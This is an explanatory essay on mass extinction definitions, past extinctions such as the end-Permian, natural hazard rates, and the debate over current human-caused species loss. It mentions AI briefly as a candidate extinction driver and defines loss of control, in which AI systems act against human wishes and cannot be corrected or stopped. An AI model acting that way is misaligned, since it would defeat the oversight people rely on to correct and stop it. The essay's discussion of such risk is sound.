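# Long-term drivers of mass extinction risk and whether AI belongs among them

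## What counts as a mass extinction and as a long-term driver

Extinction is the death of the last member of a species. About 99% of the roughly four billion species that have evolved on Earth are extinct, and new ones have usually made up for the losses. In a mass extinction, species across much of the living world die out far faster than new ones replace them. Researchers who study extinction risk ask what could cause another mass extinction and whether humans could die out too. Some of the causes they study are sudden, such as an asteroid impact. Long-term drivers, such as volcanic carbon release, global warming and habitat loss, build up over decades or far longer. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent and disputed candidate for a long-term driver. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could kill everyone outright, others argue that it could slowly weaken the institutions people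 depend on, and many doubt both claims.

The word "extinction" causes much of the confusion in this debate because it can mean the loss of most species or of a single species.

### The 75% line

The usual definition of a mass extinction comes from palaeontology. *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the loss of more than 75% of species within a geologically short interval, typically under two million years. The time limit matters because species die out and are replaced even in normal times. *Forty years later* (Marshall, 2023) gives the median lifespan of a species as about two million years, so at a constant extinction rate, half the species alive today would be gone in two million years and about 90% in 7.4 million. In a mass extinction, new species don't appear fast enough to replace those lost, and the total number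 falls. Barnosky and colleagues account for this by requiring extinction to speed up relative to the origin of new species.

Five episodes in the past 540 million years meet this standard by their estimates, and palaeontologists call them the Big Five. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, by Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, gives more recent dates.

- The Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, removed an estimated 86% of species in at least two pulses as the climate cooled and glaciers spread.
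- The Late Devonian extinction dragged on from about 370 to 360 million years ago and took some 75%, with global cooling and oxygen-starved deep water among the proposed causes.
- The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the worst, with losses of up to 96% after huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia.
- At the end of the Triassic, about 201 million years ago, eruptions around what became the Atlantic raised carbon dioxide levels, and some 80% of species disappeared.
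- The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, followed an asteroid impact and ended about 76% of species, including all the dinosaurs except the birds.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Because fossil species are hard to tell apart, palaeontologists mostly count the genera (groups of closely related species) that disappeared and estimate species losses from that. A genus disappears only when all its species do, so the share of species lost must be higher than the share of genera, but how much higher depends on assumptions. If extinctions cluster in particular genera, fewer species have to die out to produce the same loss of genera. The 96% figure for the end-Permian is the upper limit of David Raup's 1979 estimate. Steven Stanley's 2016 recalculation lowered it to 81%, and Marshall notes that if Stanley is right about all five events, only the end-Permian passes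 the 75% threshold. The fossil evidence also covers a narrow range of life. Erwin and Shen point out in the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences* that the marine record on which palaeontologists first recognised these events consists mainly of widespread, abundant, hard-bodied creatures from shallow seas.

Marshall's deeper objection is that palaeontologists picked out the Big Five on other grounds and the 75% figure only describes them after the fact. Raup and Jack Sepkoski singled out the five in 1982 because their extinction rates seemed to be well above the normal range. A year later James Quinn showed that, under a different and better-fitting statistical distribution, none of them was an outlier. The five are at the large end of a continuum, so where to set the threshold for a mass extinction is a matter of choice. Kaiho (2022), in *Extinction magnitude of animals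 in the near future*, sets it at 60% for a "major" mass extinction and adds a "minor" class at 20–50%.

Counts of past mass extinctions vary with the definition. Sepkoski's own 1986 definition set no numerical threshold. It required a substantial rise in extinction in more than one widespread major group over a relatively short time, with at least a temporary fall in diversity. Richard Bambach found 18 episodes that fit. Hatfield and colleagues observe that one could equally reserve the term for the three largest. In *A Sixth Mass Extinction?*, Linke and Clements (2024) find no unifying definition in the literature and mention a list of as many as 64 possible extinction events of all sizes. They also show that researchers working from the same records of recent extinctions disagree about whether a sixth mass extinction has begun because they use different definitions.

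The 75% threshold is still useful because it is the most familiar one and is suitably high. But nothing special happens between 74% and 76%, and losing 60% of species would be a disaster by any standard.

### Human extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being, whatever happens to other species. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, often defined as 10% or more, but not necessarily everyone. Jehn, Engler and colleagues note in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025) that common definitions also include a severe worldwide loss of well-being.

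The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for risks whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the obvious example. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

A pathogen that killed every human and harmed no other species would cause an existential catastrophe but not a mass extinction, because only one of about 1.9 million named species would be lost. Many of the others would do better, since farming, hunting and land clearance would stop.

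If 75% of species disappeared and people survived, the loss would be a mass extinction by the usual standard. Whether it would also be a global catastrophe depends on how many people died along the way, and so largely on its speed. A mass extinction spread over two million years, more than six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, could pass unnoticed by any single generation. The same loss over two centuries could wreck harvests and fisheries. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. Barnosky and colleagues expect biodiversity to need millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, but human civilisation would not necessarily stay ruined for as long.

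The opposite case is a worldwide tyranny that lasts forever and kills nobody. Ord's definition makes this an existential catastrophe, even though every species survives, including ours. It qualifies only because it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as an endurable risk, despite its horror, because humanity could eventually recover. People living under such a regime probably could not tell whether it was permanent.

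*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recalls a novel by Olaf Stapledon in which humanity dwindles to 35 people, whose descendants evolve into a new human species. *Homo sapiens* is gone, but its lineage survives. This is not extinction by Bostrom's wording, because intelligent life that began on Earth still exists. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves also allows for successors, holding that an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if humans, or beings like them in the relevant ways, were living equally good lives on other planets.

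Intelligent machines might qualify as humanity's successors. If they do, a world in which everyone is dead and the machines flourish would be human extinction but not clearly an existential catastrophe. It is safer to use "human extinction" as a biological term and argue about the value of the machines separately.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and drivers

A hazard is an event or process that can kill, such as an impact, a war or a pathogen. Vulnerability is a feature of a species, ecosystem or society that makes a hazard more damaging. If a city buys all its grain from one valley, a drought in that valley is the hazard and the reliance on a single supplier is the vulnerability. Jehn and colleagues report that early research on global catastrophes mostly studied the big hazards one at a time, and that critics have since urged the field to adopt the approach of disaster science. That approach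 also covers exposure (who or what lies in the hazard's path) and response (what people do about it, including their mistakes).

A long-term driver is a cause that builds up or persists over decades or longer and raises the chance of extinction. It may be a slow hazard, such as warming, or a growing vulnerability. A driver that raises total existential risk by making other hazards more likely or deadlier is also a risk factor.

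The end of the Cretaceous is the best-studied case in which a sudden hazard may have struck when life was already under strain. The trigger, the event that set off the extinction, was an asteroid impact on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Dust, soot and sulphate particles filled the air, the planet cooled abruptly and photosynthesis broke down. But the eruptions that built India's Deccan Traps, an enormous stack of lava flows, had been going on for hundreds of thousands of years by then, and they may already have weakened life on Earth.

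In *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024) estimated past temperatures from fossil peat in North Dakota and Colorado. Soil bacteria adjust the fats in their membranes to the surrounding temperature, so the fats preserved in the peat give a rough temperature record. The team found about 3°C of warming over the last 100,000 years of the Cretaceous, interrupted by a cooling of 2–5°C some 30,000 years before the impact. The cold spell coincided with the peak of a major phase of eruption and lasted no more than 10,000 years, and temperatures recovered well before the extinction. Of 17 groups of flowering plants present before the cold spell, 15 were still there at the end of the Cretaceous or later. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that the volcanoes may have stressed ecosystems but were not the main cause of the extinction.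 The margin of error in the temperature estimates, nearly 5°C either way, is as large as the changes they found, though two sites 750 kilometres apart show the same pattern.

Researchers disagree about how much the eruptions contributed. *Recurring volcanic winters during the latest Cretaceous* reports that lavas from shortly before the extinction were rich in sulphur, and infers repeated short drops in global temperature that strained ecosystems long before the asteroid arrived. *Continental flood basalts do not drive later Phanerozoic extinctions* (Henehan and Witts, 2023) argues against treating all great eruptions alike. By the Cretaceous, shell-building plankton had laid down a store of carbonate on the deep sea floor. This carbonate dissolves as carbon dioxide enters the ocean and counters the acidity, so the seas could withstand eruptions that would have done more harm in the Permian.

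A more general theory gives both causes a role. Arens and West (2016), in *Press-pulse*, distinguish a "press", which strains ecosystems over many generations, from a "pulse", which is sudden and deadly. They compared extinction levels in 73 intervals over roughly the past 250 million years. High extinction was most frequent in intervals with both massive eruptions and an impact, and neither had a statistically detectable effect alone. Because this pairing could not explain every interval of high extinction, they proposed more broadly that the greatest extinctions need some kind of press and some kind of pulse together. The evidence is a correlation that rests on the few intervals in which both occurred. For the end-Cretaceous extinction, the asteroid's role as trigger is well supported, while the Deccan eruptions remain a plausible background stress of unknown importance. The survival of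 those 15 plant groups does not rule out such a stress, because a weakened ecosystem can keep nearly all its species until a pulse hits it.

### Two meanings of "long-term"

Arens and West's terms give an odd result when applied to the present. In Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *New theory of mass extinction sheds light on Earth's cataclysmic past*, West describes human manipulation of the environment since the advent of agriculture as a press and industrialisation as the pulse, even though industrialisation is more than two centuries old. A change that is sudden on a geological timescale can be very slow for a government, and "decades or longer" refers to a human timescale.

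"Long-term" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a cause that acts slowly or an outcome that is far off, and these don't always occur together. An asteroid due in 50,000 years is a distant danger, but it would do its damage quickly. Warming acts slowly, but some of its damage has already occurred. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for cases where a population has declined so far that the species will probably die out later even if the pressure stops. Clearing a forest in one season can therefore lead to extinctions a century later.

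Slow causes matter partly because small risks accumulate. The annual hazard rate is the probability that an extinction-causing event happens in a given year. If it stayed at 0.1%, the chance of at least one such event would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century, and about 63% over a thousand years. A transition risk, by contrast, comes from going through a change once. If AI will be dangerous only until people learn to control it, it poses a transition risk, and it would be a mistake to add that risk up century after century.

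### Three tests for a candidate driver

1. Does the cause build up or persist over decades or longer? An asteroid strike does not. Nuclear war needs more care: the exchange itself might take hours, but the arsenals have existed since the 1940s. Claims about AI divide here as well. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, could happen quickly. Gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, could not.

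2. Does it raise extinction risk by itself or through other hazards? A cause that works through other hazards can be important even if nobody can describe how it would kill everyone on its own. Its defenders then have to say which hazards it makes worse, and by how much.

3. Whose extinction does it threaten? The fossil record shows what volcanism and impacts did to shelled animals in shallow seas. It is much weaker evidence about a single species that lives on every continent, stores food and can see some dangers coming. The inference fails in the other direction too, since a weapon capable of killing every human being might leave most other species alone.

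## Natural causes of extinction over millions of years

The end-Permian extinction is the clearest known case of a slow natural cause killing most species. Nobody has found convincing evidence of an asteroid impact at that date, so the Siberian eruptions are the main suspected cause. Many of the species that died lived in seas thousands of kilometres from the lava, and the eruptions killed them by changing the air and the water.

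### The end-Permian extinction step by step

The eruptions built the Siberian Traps, a flood basalt (stack of lava flows) like India's Deccan Traps. The gas did more damage than the lava. *The great catastrophe* (Wignall and Bond, 2023) suggests that magma first baked the surrounding rocks, which gave off a modest amount of carbon dioxide, and that the main eruptions then released far more. *Massive and rapid predominantly volcanic CO2 emission during the end-Permian mass extinction* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares carbon isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of carbon) from land and sea with a computer model of the Earth, and concludes that most of the carbon came quickly and from the volcanoes. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting carbon dioxide level at about 4,000 parts per million (ppm), roughly ten times today's.

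Carbon dioxide traps heat, and the surface of the sea warmed by about 10°C. Researchers infer this from oxygen isotopes in fossils, but different fossils give different timings. The teeth of conodonts, small eel-like animals, suggest that the water had warmed only a few degrees when the first wave of extinction struck, while the shells of ostracods, tiny crustaceans, suggest that it had already warmed by the full 10°C. Wignall and Bond leave the conflict unresolved. If the conodont timing is right, extreme heat can hardly have caused the first wave, though it could have contributed to the second.

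South China has the best record of these waves. The first eliminated about 60% of species there, perhaps in as little as 1,000 years. The second came about 55,000 years later and eliminated about 70% of the species then present, which were a mix of Permian survivors and newer species. The driver lasted for tens of thousands of years or more, but much of the extinction happened in two short bursts.

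Loss of oxygen is the best-supported cause of death in the sea. Warm water holds less oxygen, while the animals living in it need more. In one simulation that matches the regional evidence well, warming also brought heavier rain to high latitudes, which sent fresh water into the northern ocean. Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so less surface water sank and less oxygen reached the depths. Uranium isotopes in rocks from the western Tethys, an ancient tropical ocean, point to a spread of oxygen-free water during both waves of extinction. The pattern of deaths also fits, since seafloor life suffered most and fish survived comparatively well. However, chromium isotopes from South China date the loss of oxygen to the interval between the waves.

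The evidence for acidification is much weaker. Dissolved carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which makes it harder for animals to build shells. Raia and colleagues list acidification among the main causes of death, but Wignall and Bond find no compelling evidence for it. Boron isotopes, one of the few guides to ancient acidity, give different timings in different studies, and neither timing closely matches the waves of extinction. Limestone built by microbes spread through tropical seas just after the first wave, which is hard to explain if the water was corrosive. Thin-shelled animals died along with thick-shelled ones, and so did sponges with skeletons of silica, which acidity harms much less. *Bioindicators of severe ocean acidification are absent from the end-Permian mass extinction* reaches a similar conclusion from biological evidence. Acidity may have killed shelled animals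 in cold northern seas, but that was about 2.3 million years earlier.

On land, vegetation collapsed tens to hundreds of thousands of years before the first wave of marine extinctions. *Hyperthermal-driven mass extinctions* (Benton, 2018) attributes the damage on land to heat and drought, which shrank the habitable area, and to acid rain, which stripped away forests and soils. Temperatures reached 35–40°C, at which most plants and animals suffer serious physical damage. Raia and colleagues add wildfires, erosion and a surge of mercury from the land. They also describe animals struggling to get enough oxygen, because heat raised their need for it while the air contained less. They judge that extinction was less severe on land than at sea.

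The number of species took 1 to 8 million years to return to roughly its earlier level, according to *Thallium Isotopes Across the Smithian‐Spathian Boundary*.

### Which steps recur in other extinctions

Warming, acidification and oxygen loss have followed large releases of carbon so often that researchers call them the "deadly trio". Raia and colleagues find the same combination at the end of the Triassic and in lesser crises during the Jurassic and Cretaceous. It also appeared about 56 million years ago, at the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, when volcanism in the North Atlantic set off 5–8°C of warming that lasted less than 200,000 years. Some 30–50% of foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) on the deep-sea floor died out. Mammals evolved smaller bodies, but extinction on land was modest.

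The steps don't always come in the same order, and some can be missing. At the end of the Triassic, fully oxygen-free conditions developed only 200,000–250,000 years after the extinction, so they can't have caused it. The Late Ordovician extinction came with global glaciation instead of warming, although the sea may have lost oxygen then too. The Late Devonian had no volcanism or warming on the end-Permian scale, and the end-Cretaceous extinction required an asteroid impact. A large change in climate is the nearest thing to a common factor among the Big Five, and its size and speed seem to matter at least as much as whether the climate warmed or cooled.

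### How often natural hazards strike

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published estimates for the main natural hazards. The hazards include supernovae (exploding stars) and gamma-ray bursts (brief, intense beams of radiation from stellar explosions), both of which could harm life from a great distance.

| Hazard | Average interval between events |
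|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, 1 km across or more | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid impact, 5 km across or more | 6 million years |
| Supereruption, about 1,000 cubic km of material or more | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, depending on the study |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years |
| Supernova that threatens Earth | 100 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst that threatens Earth | 170 million years |

These figures are averages, and the events don't happen at regular intervals. Some of the figures are also very uncertain. The two estimates for supereruptions differ by a factor of about 65. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives a lower rate for stellar explosions that threaten Earth, about three in a billion per year, or one every 330 million years.

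How often supereruptions happen is also a poor guide to how deadly they are. If they happen every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, was once thought to have nearly wiped out humanity. Archaeologists have since found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Early simulations produced global cooling of 8–17°C, but Baum cites newer ones with less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived. A severe but short crisis could still have left no trace.

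Some researchers think a 1 km asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe, and impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis may happen only once every 15 million years. Astronomers have already found more than 90% of the large asteroids and comets that pass near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it. The danger over the next few centuries is therefore lower than the long-run average.

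Among natural causes, flood basalts have the worst extinction record, but most don't cause a catastrophe on the scale of the end-Permian extinction. A rate of one flood basalt every 32 million years implies about eight in the past 250 million years, a period that includes only three of the Big Five mass extinctions. The Big Five average about one every 108 million years, while all 18 of Bambach's extinction episodes average one every 30 million years.

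### A hotter Sun and a new supercontinent

Some natural drivers are far slower than any eruption. In about 250 million years, plate movements will probably bring the continents into a single landmass, which geologists call Pangea Ultima. *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) simulates its climate. The landmass would heat up because much of it would lie far from the moderating influence of the sea, the Sun would be about 2.5% brighter, and volcanic activity would keep carbon dioxide at a predicted 410–816 ppm.

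The University of Bristol's *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals* (2023) describes temperatures of 40–70°C across much of the planet. Only 8–16% of the land would be habitable for mammals, which have never evolved much greater heat tolerance. The science magazine Nautilus points out that the result depends on one forecast of where the continents will end up. A supercontinent nearer a pole might be much less hostile.

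Farnsworth and colleagues use "mass extinction" to mean a mass extinction of mammals. Mammals are a tiny fraction of all species, so losing every one of them would fall far short of the 75% threshold. The mammals lost would be distant descendants of today's, because species typically last only a couple of million years and few if any of today's mammal species would still be alive by then.

The Sun brightens steadily as it ages, but the weathering of rocks has so far kept the Earth from overheating. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, reacts with silicate rocks and ends up as carbonate on the seafloor, and volcanoes later return it to the air. Warmth speeds up weathering, so more carbon dioxide leaves the air when the climate is hotter, which cools it again. As the Sun brightens further, this could leave too little carbon dioxide for plants. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated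 that most plants would run short within 100 million years. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting extended the limit to 900 million years, because maize, sugar cane and other "C4" plants can live on as little as 10 ppm.

More recent work suggests that heat rather than carbon dioxide starvation will kill the last land plants. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that weathering responds less to temperature than earlier researchers assumed. In Caldeira and Kasting's model, 10°C of warming doubles the rate of weathering if carbon dioxide stays the same. With a mid-range value from newer estimates of this temperature dependence, the rate rises by only about a third. Carbon dioxide then falls more slowly, and for a time rises again. Plants survive for another 1.6 billion years if they die at an average temperature of 50°C,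 or 1.86 billion if they can stand 65°C. The higher limit is generous because it comes from a hot-spring grass that withstands such heat only with the help of a fungus, which must carry a particular virus.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and got similar results. If weathering responds weakly to heat, the Earth becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion. If it responds strongly, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm, the usual limit for C4 plants, in 1.35 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds reactions on the ocean floor, which could shorten the biosphere's life, but still finds that it will probably last at least another billion years.

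Animals could run out of oxygen while the planet is still cool enough for them. Photosynthesis replenishes the oxygen in the air, and in 2021 Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard forecast that oxygen will fall rapidly as plants starve, roughly a billion years from now. They assumed that weathering responds strongly to temperature, and they used an older type of climate model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf found usually exaggerates the warming from a brighter Sun. If plants don't starve, the oxygen could last longer.

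### A limit on the natural risk to humans

To estimate the chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity much sooner than that, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from how long humans have already survived. Adding up the known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of, but humanity's survival time reflects every natural danger, known or unknown.

Suppose the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant, m. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − m)ᵀ, which is almost exactly exp(−mT) when m is small.

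*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. To find the rate at which the chance would be 10%, set

exp(−200,000m) = 0.1

m = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

That is about 1 in 87,000 a year. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, is about two million years old, and using that figure for T makes m ten times smaller, or about 1 in 870,000 a year. A much stricter test, which rules out only rates that would have given humans less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, puts the limit at about 1 in 14,000 a year.

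The 10% figure is the chance that humans would have survived this long if the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000. This differs from the chance that the rate really is that high, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the evidence. The 1 in 87,000 figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the risk, and the true rate could be far lower.

The limit for the genus needs more caution, because a genus can outlast many of its species, as ours has outlasted Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*. The median species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, the uncorrected figure implies a risk of about 1 in 900,000 a year, almost exactly the limit for the genus. The highest estimate for mammals in general, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, is about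 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above that limit. Both rates are well below 1 in 87,000, so that is the safer limit to use.

These rates are also much higher than the rate of mass extinctions. A typical mammal species is far more likely to go extinct in ordinary times, through competition or gradual environmental change, than in a catastrophe that also kills most other species.

### Could the record of survival be misleading?

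People could not be here to study a history in which their ancestors died out. If it takes 200,000 years to develop the science needed to date fossils, anyone who can date them will find that their species has survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous the world was. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories produce observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for observer selection bias by adding a second random event to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest version, this event is equally likely to happen in any year. Even when they made the event extremely unlikely, the 10% limit rose only from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

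The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so early. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million. Nearly every species would die out before developing science. The exceptions would usually have existed for only about 1,000 years when they developed it, so a history of 200,000 years would still be very surprising.

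This reasoning fails if science could not have developed earlier. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, only the last 5,000 years of survival would count as evidence, and the upper limit on extinction risk would rise to about 1 in 2,200 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That shows that culture developed at different speeds in different places, but it is weak evidence that people could have learned to date fossils much earlier.

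Fossil extinction rates for other animals provide better evidence. They should be largely free of this bias, because whether some mammal died out 20 million years ago has little to do with whether humans can now do science. These rates are also below 1 in 87,000.

### Old hazards and modern weaknesses

The calculation also assumes that natural risks have not risen. Baum objects that people now depend on systems that early humans never had. In 1859 a solar storm, the Carrington event, disrupted telegraph networks. Estimates of how often a storm that strong occurs range from once in 100 years to once in 500. For most of human history such storms did practically no harm, but one today could damage power grids and satellites.

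A disease that would once have killed an isolated group and left no trace could now spread around the world. Even a small asteroid could be dangerous if someone mistook its explosion for a nuclear attack, and Baum counts seven impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. Civilisation has also never been through an ice age, although greenhouse gas emissions will probably delay the next one by at least 30,000 years.

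Most of these examples are about the collapse of civilisation, which Baum thinks could matter nearly as much as extinction. They are less convincing as an objection to a limit on extinction risk. Losing the power grid could kill a great many people, but humans lived without electricity for almost all of their history. Pandemics are a harder case, because Baum argues that the risk of extinction from natural disease could be high today even though early humans survived.

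Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse. But for natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern life must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 under their most cautious limit on that risk, or by at least 870 under their limit for the genus Homo. Nearly all of the danger would then come from how people live now, so it would make little sense to call it natural.

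## Human-caused species loss and the thresholds of past mass extinctions

Hatfield and colleagues date the start of human-caused extinctions to about 130,000 years ago, long before people burned coal. By the end of the last ice age, nearly two thirds of the genera of very large land animals had disappeared, though researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed. When people later settled remote islands, bringing rats and other animals with them, many flightless birds died out. About 12% of all bird species have gone extinct in those 130,000 years, most of them on islands.

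Most of the current harm to species comes from five human causes. Clearing land for farms and towns destroys habitat and breaks up what is left. Exploitation means hunting, fishing or harvesting a species faster than it can breed. Invasive species, which people carry to new places, eat native species or compete with them. They have contributed to a third of recorded animal extinctions. Pollution includes fertiliser that runs off fields into coastal seas, where it feeds microbes that use up the oxygen. The fifth cause, global warming, has so far contributed to few recorded extinctions; a 2024 count found at least 41. One was the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent known only from one small island that was hit by erosion and storms.

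All five causes build up over decades, so they pass the first test for a long-term driver. It is less clear whether together they could cause a mass extinction.

### How many species have gone

The two sides disagree about whether a mass extinction has begun, though neither claims that 75% of species have already died out. The argument starts with how many species have disappeared since 1500, the usual starting date for modern records.

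*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes an analysis by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 recorded extinctions of plant and animal species over the past 500 years. These species make up less than 0.05% of all named species.

Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, argue that the true figure could be more than a hundred times higher. Most counts rely on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of species and their extinction risk. Assessors have covered nearly all birds and mammals but only a tiny fraction of invertebrates, and an unassessed species cannot be listed as extinct. One sceptic took the absence of extinct tiger beetles from the list as evidence that they were doing well, when assessors had looked at only four of more than 2,300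 species. The list also misses extinct parasites, such as six species of lice that died out along with the birds they lived on.

Cowie and colleagues studied molluscs because snails leave shells behind. On the Pacific island of Rurutu, for instance, searchers found empty shells from 19 native snail species but no live snails from any of them. The team's global estimate has three steps.

1. Experts assessed a random sample of 200 land snail species from around the world, and the results suggested that 10–17% of all land snails had died out.
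2. Cowie and colleagues assumed that the same share of all other species on land and in fresh water had gone.
3. About three quarters of species live outside the sea, and known marine extinctions are close to zero, so the team multiplied the share by 0.75.

The result is a loss of 7.5–13% of all named species since 1500, or 150,000–260,000 out of roughly two million.

The second step is the weak one, and Cowie and colleagues themselves call it bold. Many land snails live on a single island or limestone outcrop, which makes them easy to wipe out. About half of all known species are insects, and many can fly. Butterflies and dragonflies seem to have suffered less than insects in general, perhaps because they travel further and have larger ranges. If land snails have died out at three times the average rate for species outside the sea, the total loss falls to about 2.5–4%. That would still be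 more than fifty times the recorded figure, so the Red List almost certainly undercounts extinctions severely, even if land snails are a poor guide to other species.

Few of these extinctions have been in the sea so far. Cowie and colleagues count three extinctions among some 44,000 species of marine mollusc and only one documented extinction of a truly marine fish. Marine fossils are the main evidence for the Big Five, and a palaeontologist in the far future who relied on them would find little trace of the losses to date. Most of the lost island species would also be missing from the record, because small oceanic islands rarely preserve fossils. Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the fossil record would understate the current extinction rate by 66–98%.

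### Whether extinction is speeding up

Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020), in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, argue that a sixth mass extinction is under way and accelerating. Much of their evidence is the disappearance of thousands of populations of critically endangered vertebrates in a century. In 2023 Ceballos and Ehrlich extended the argument to genera of land vertebrates. KVIA reports that they told CNN the species lost in the previous century would normally have taken thousands of years to disappear.

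Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, checked the claim about genera against every group on the Red List. They found that 102 of the 22,760 genera with at least one assessed species (0.45%) had died out since 1500. More than half were birds or mammals, 76% lived only on islands, and most contained a single species. Taxonomists also put fewer species in each bird or mammal genus (under five on average) than in each frog or lizard genus (10 to 15), so the same number of species extinctions can remove more genera of birds than of frogs.

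Ceballos and Ehrlich totaled the losses by century. Wiens and Saban agree that the twentieth century was the worst overall for genera, but when they sorted the losses by decade, they found that the worst were the 1870s, the 1890s and the first decade of the 1900s, with a decline since then. In the analysis of 912 species, extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) also peaked about a century ago.

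Some of this slowdown is probably real. Conservation has saved birds and mammals, and many of the most vulnerable island species had already gone extinct. Some of it may reflect slow record-keeping, because biologists can wait decades before declaring a missing species extinct. Wiens and Saban tested this by adding 37 "possibly extinct" genera, whose losses peaked in the 1960s, and the overall peak did not shift. The evidence for insects is much thinner. The IUCN has assessed only 2,532 of 89,311 insect genera, and if the rest have gone extinct in the same proportion, about 139 more extinct genera are missing from the count.

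Even if extinctions have really slowed since 1900, the decline offers little reassurance about the future, because the causes have changed. Invasive species on islands caused most past extinctions, whereas most species now in danger live on continents and are losing their habitat. Stolte reports that a group's past extinctions were a weak predictor of its present risk, which also undermines forecasts that simply extend past extinction rates.

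Ceballos and Ehrlich think the number of extinct species is the wrong measure. In Buehler (2025), *A sixth mass extinction? Not so fast, some scientists say*, Ehrlich argues that it hardly matters how many insect species survive if each is reduced to one small population. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) likewise describes ecosystems where populations are still shrinking while recorded extinctions slow. These declines are a serious loss in themselves and can lead to extinction later. But a mass extinction is by definition a loss of species, so shrinking populations are better evidence that one could happen than that one has started.

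The fossil record does give Ehrlich some support. Hatfield and colleagues point out that a common species that becomes rare can drop out of the record without dying out. Some of the species that seem to have been lost in past extinctions may only have become rare, and a future palaeontologist might mistake today's shrinking populations for a mass extinction.

### Comparing centuries with millions of years

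Both sides also disagree about what to make of extinction rates. Researchers usually count extinctions per million species-years, so one extinction a year among a million species is a rate of 1. Most estimates of the background rate, the rate in ordinary times, are between 0.1 and 1, though one for mammals is about 2. The lower end of Cowie and colleagues' estimate gives

150,000 extinctions / (2 million species × 500 years) = 150 per million species-years

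and the upper end gives 260. Even if one counts only the 638 molluscs that they consider extinct, out of about 80,000 known species, the rate is 16. Barnosky and colleagues also found that current rates are higher than the fossil record would lead one to expect.

These comparisons can mislead because extinctions come in bursts. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 species die out in one century and none die out in the next 9,900 years. A biologist who measures only the first century gets a rate of 100 extinctions per million species-years. A palaeontologist who cannot distinguish events less than 10,000 years apart in the rock record gets a rate of 1. Both measurements are correct, but comparing them would make extinction appear to have sped up a hundredfold.

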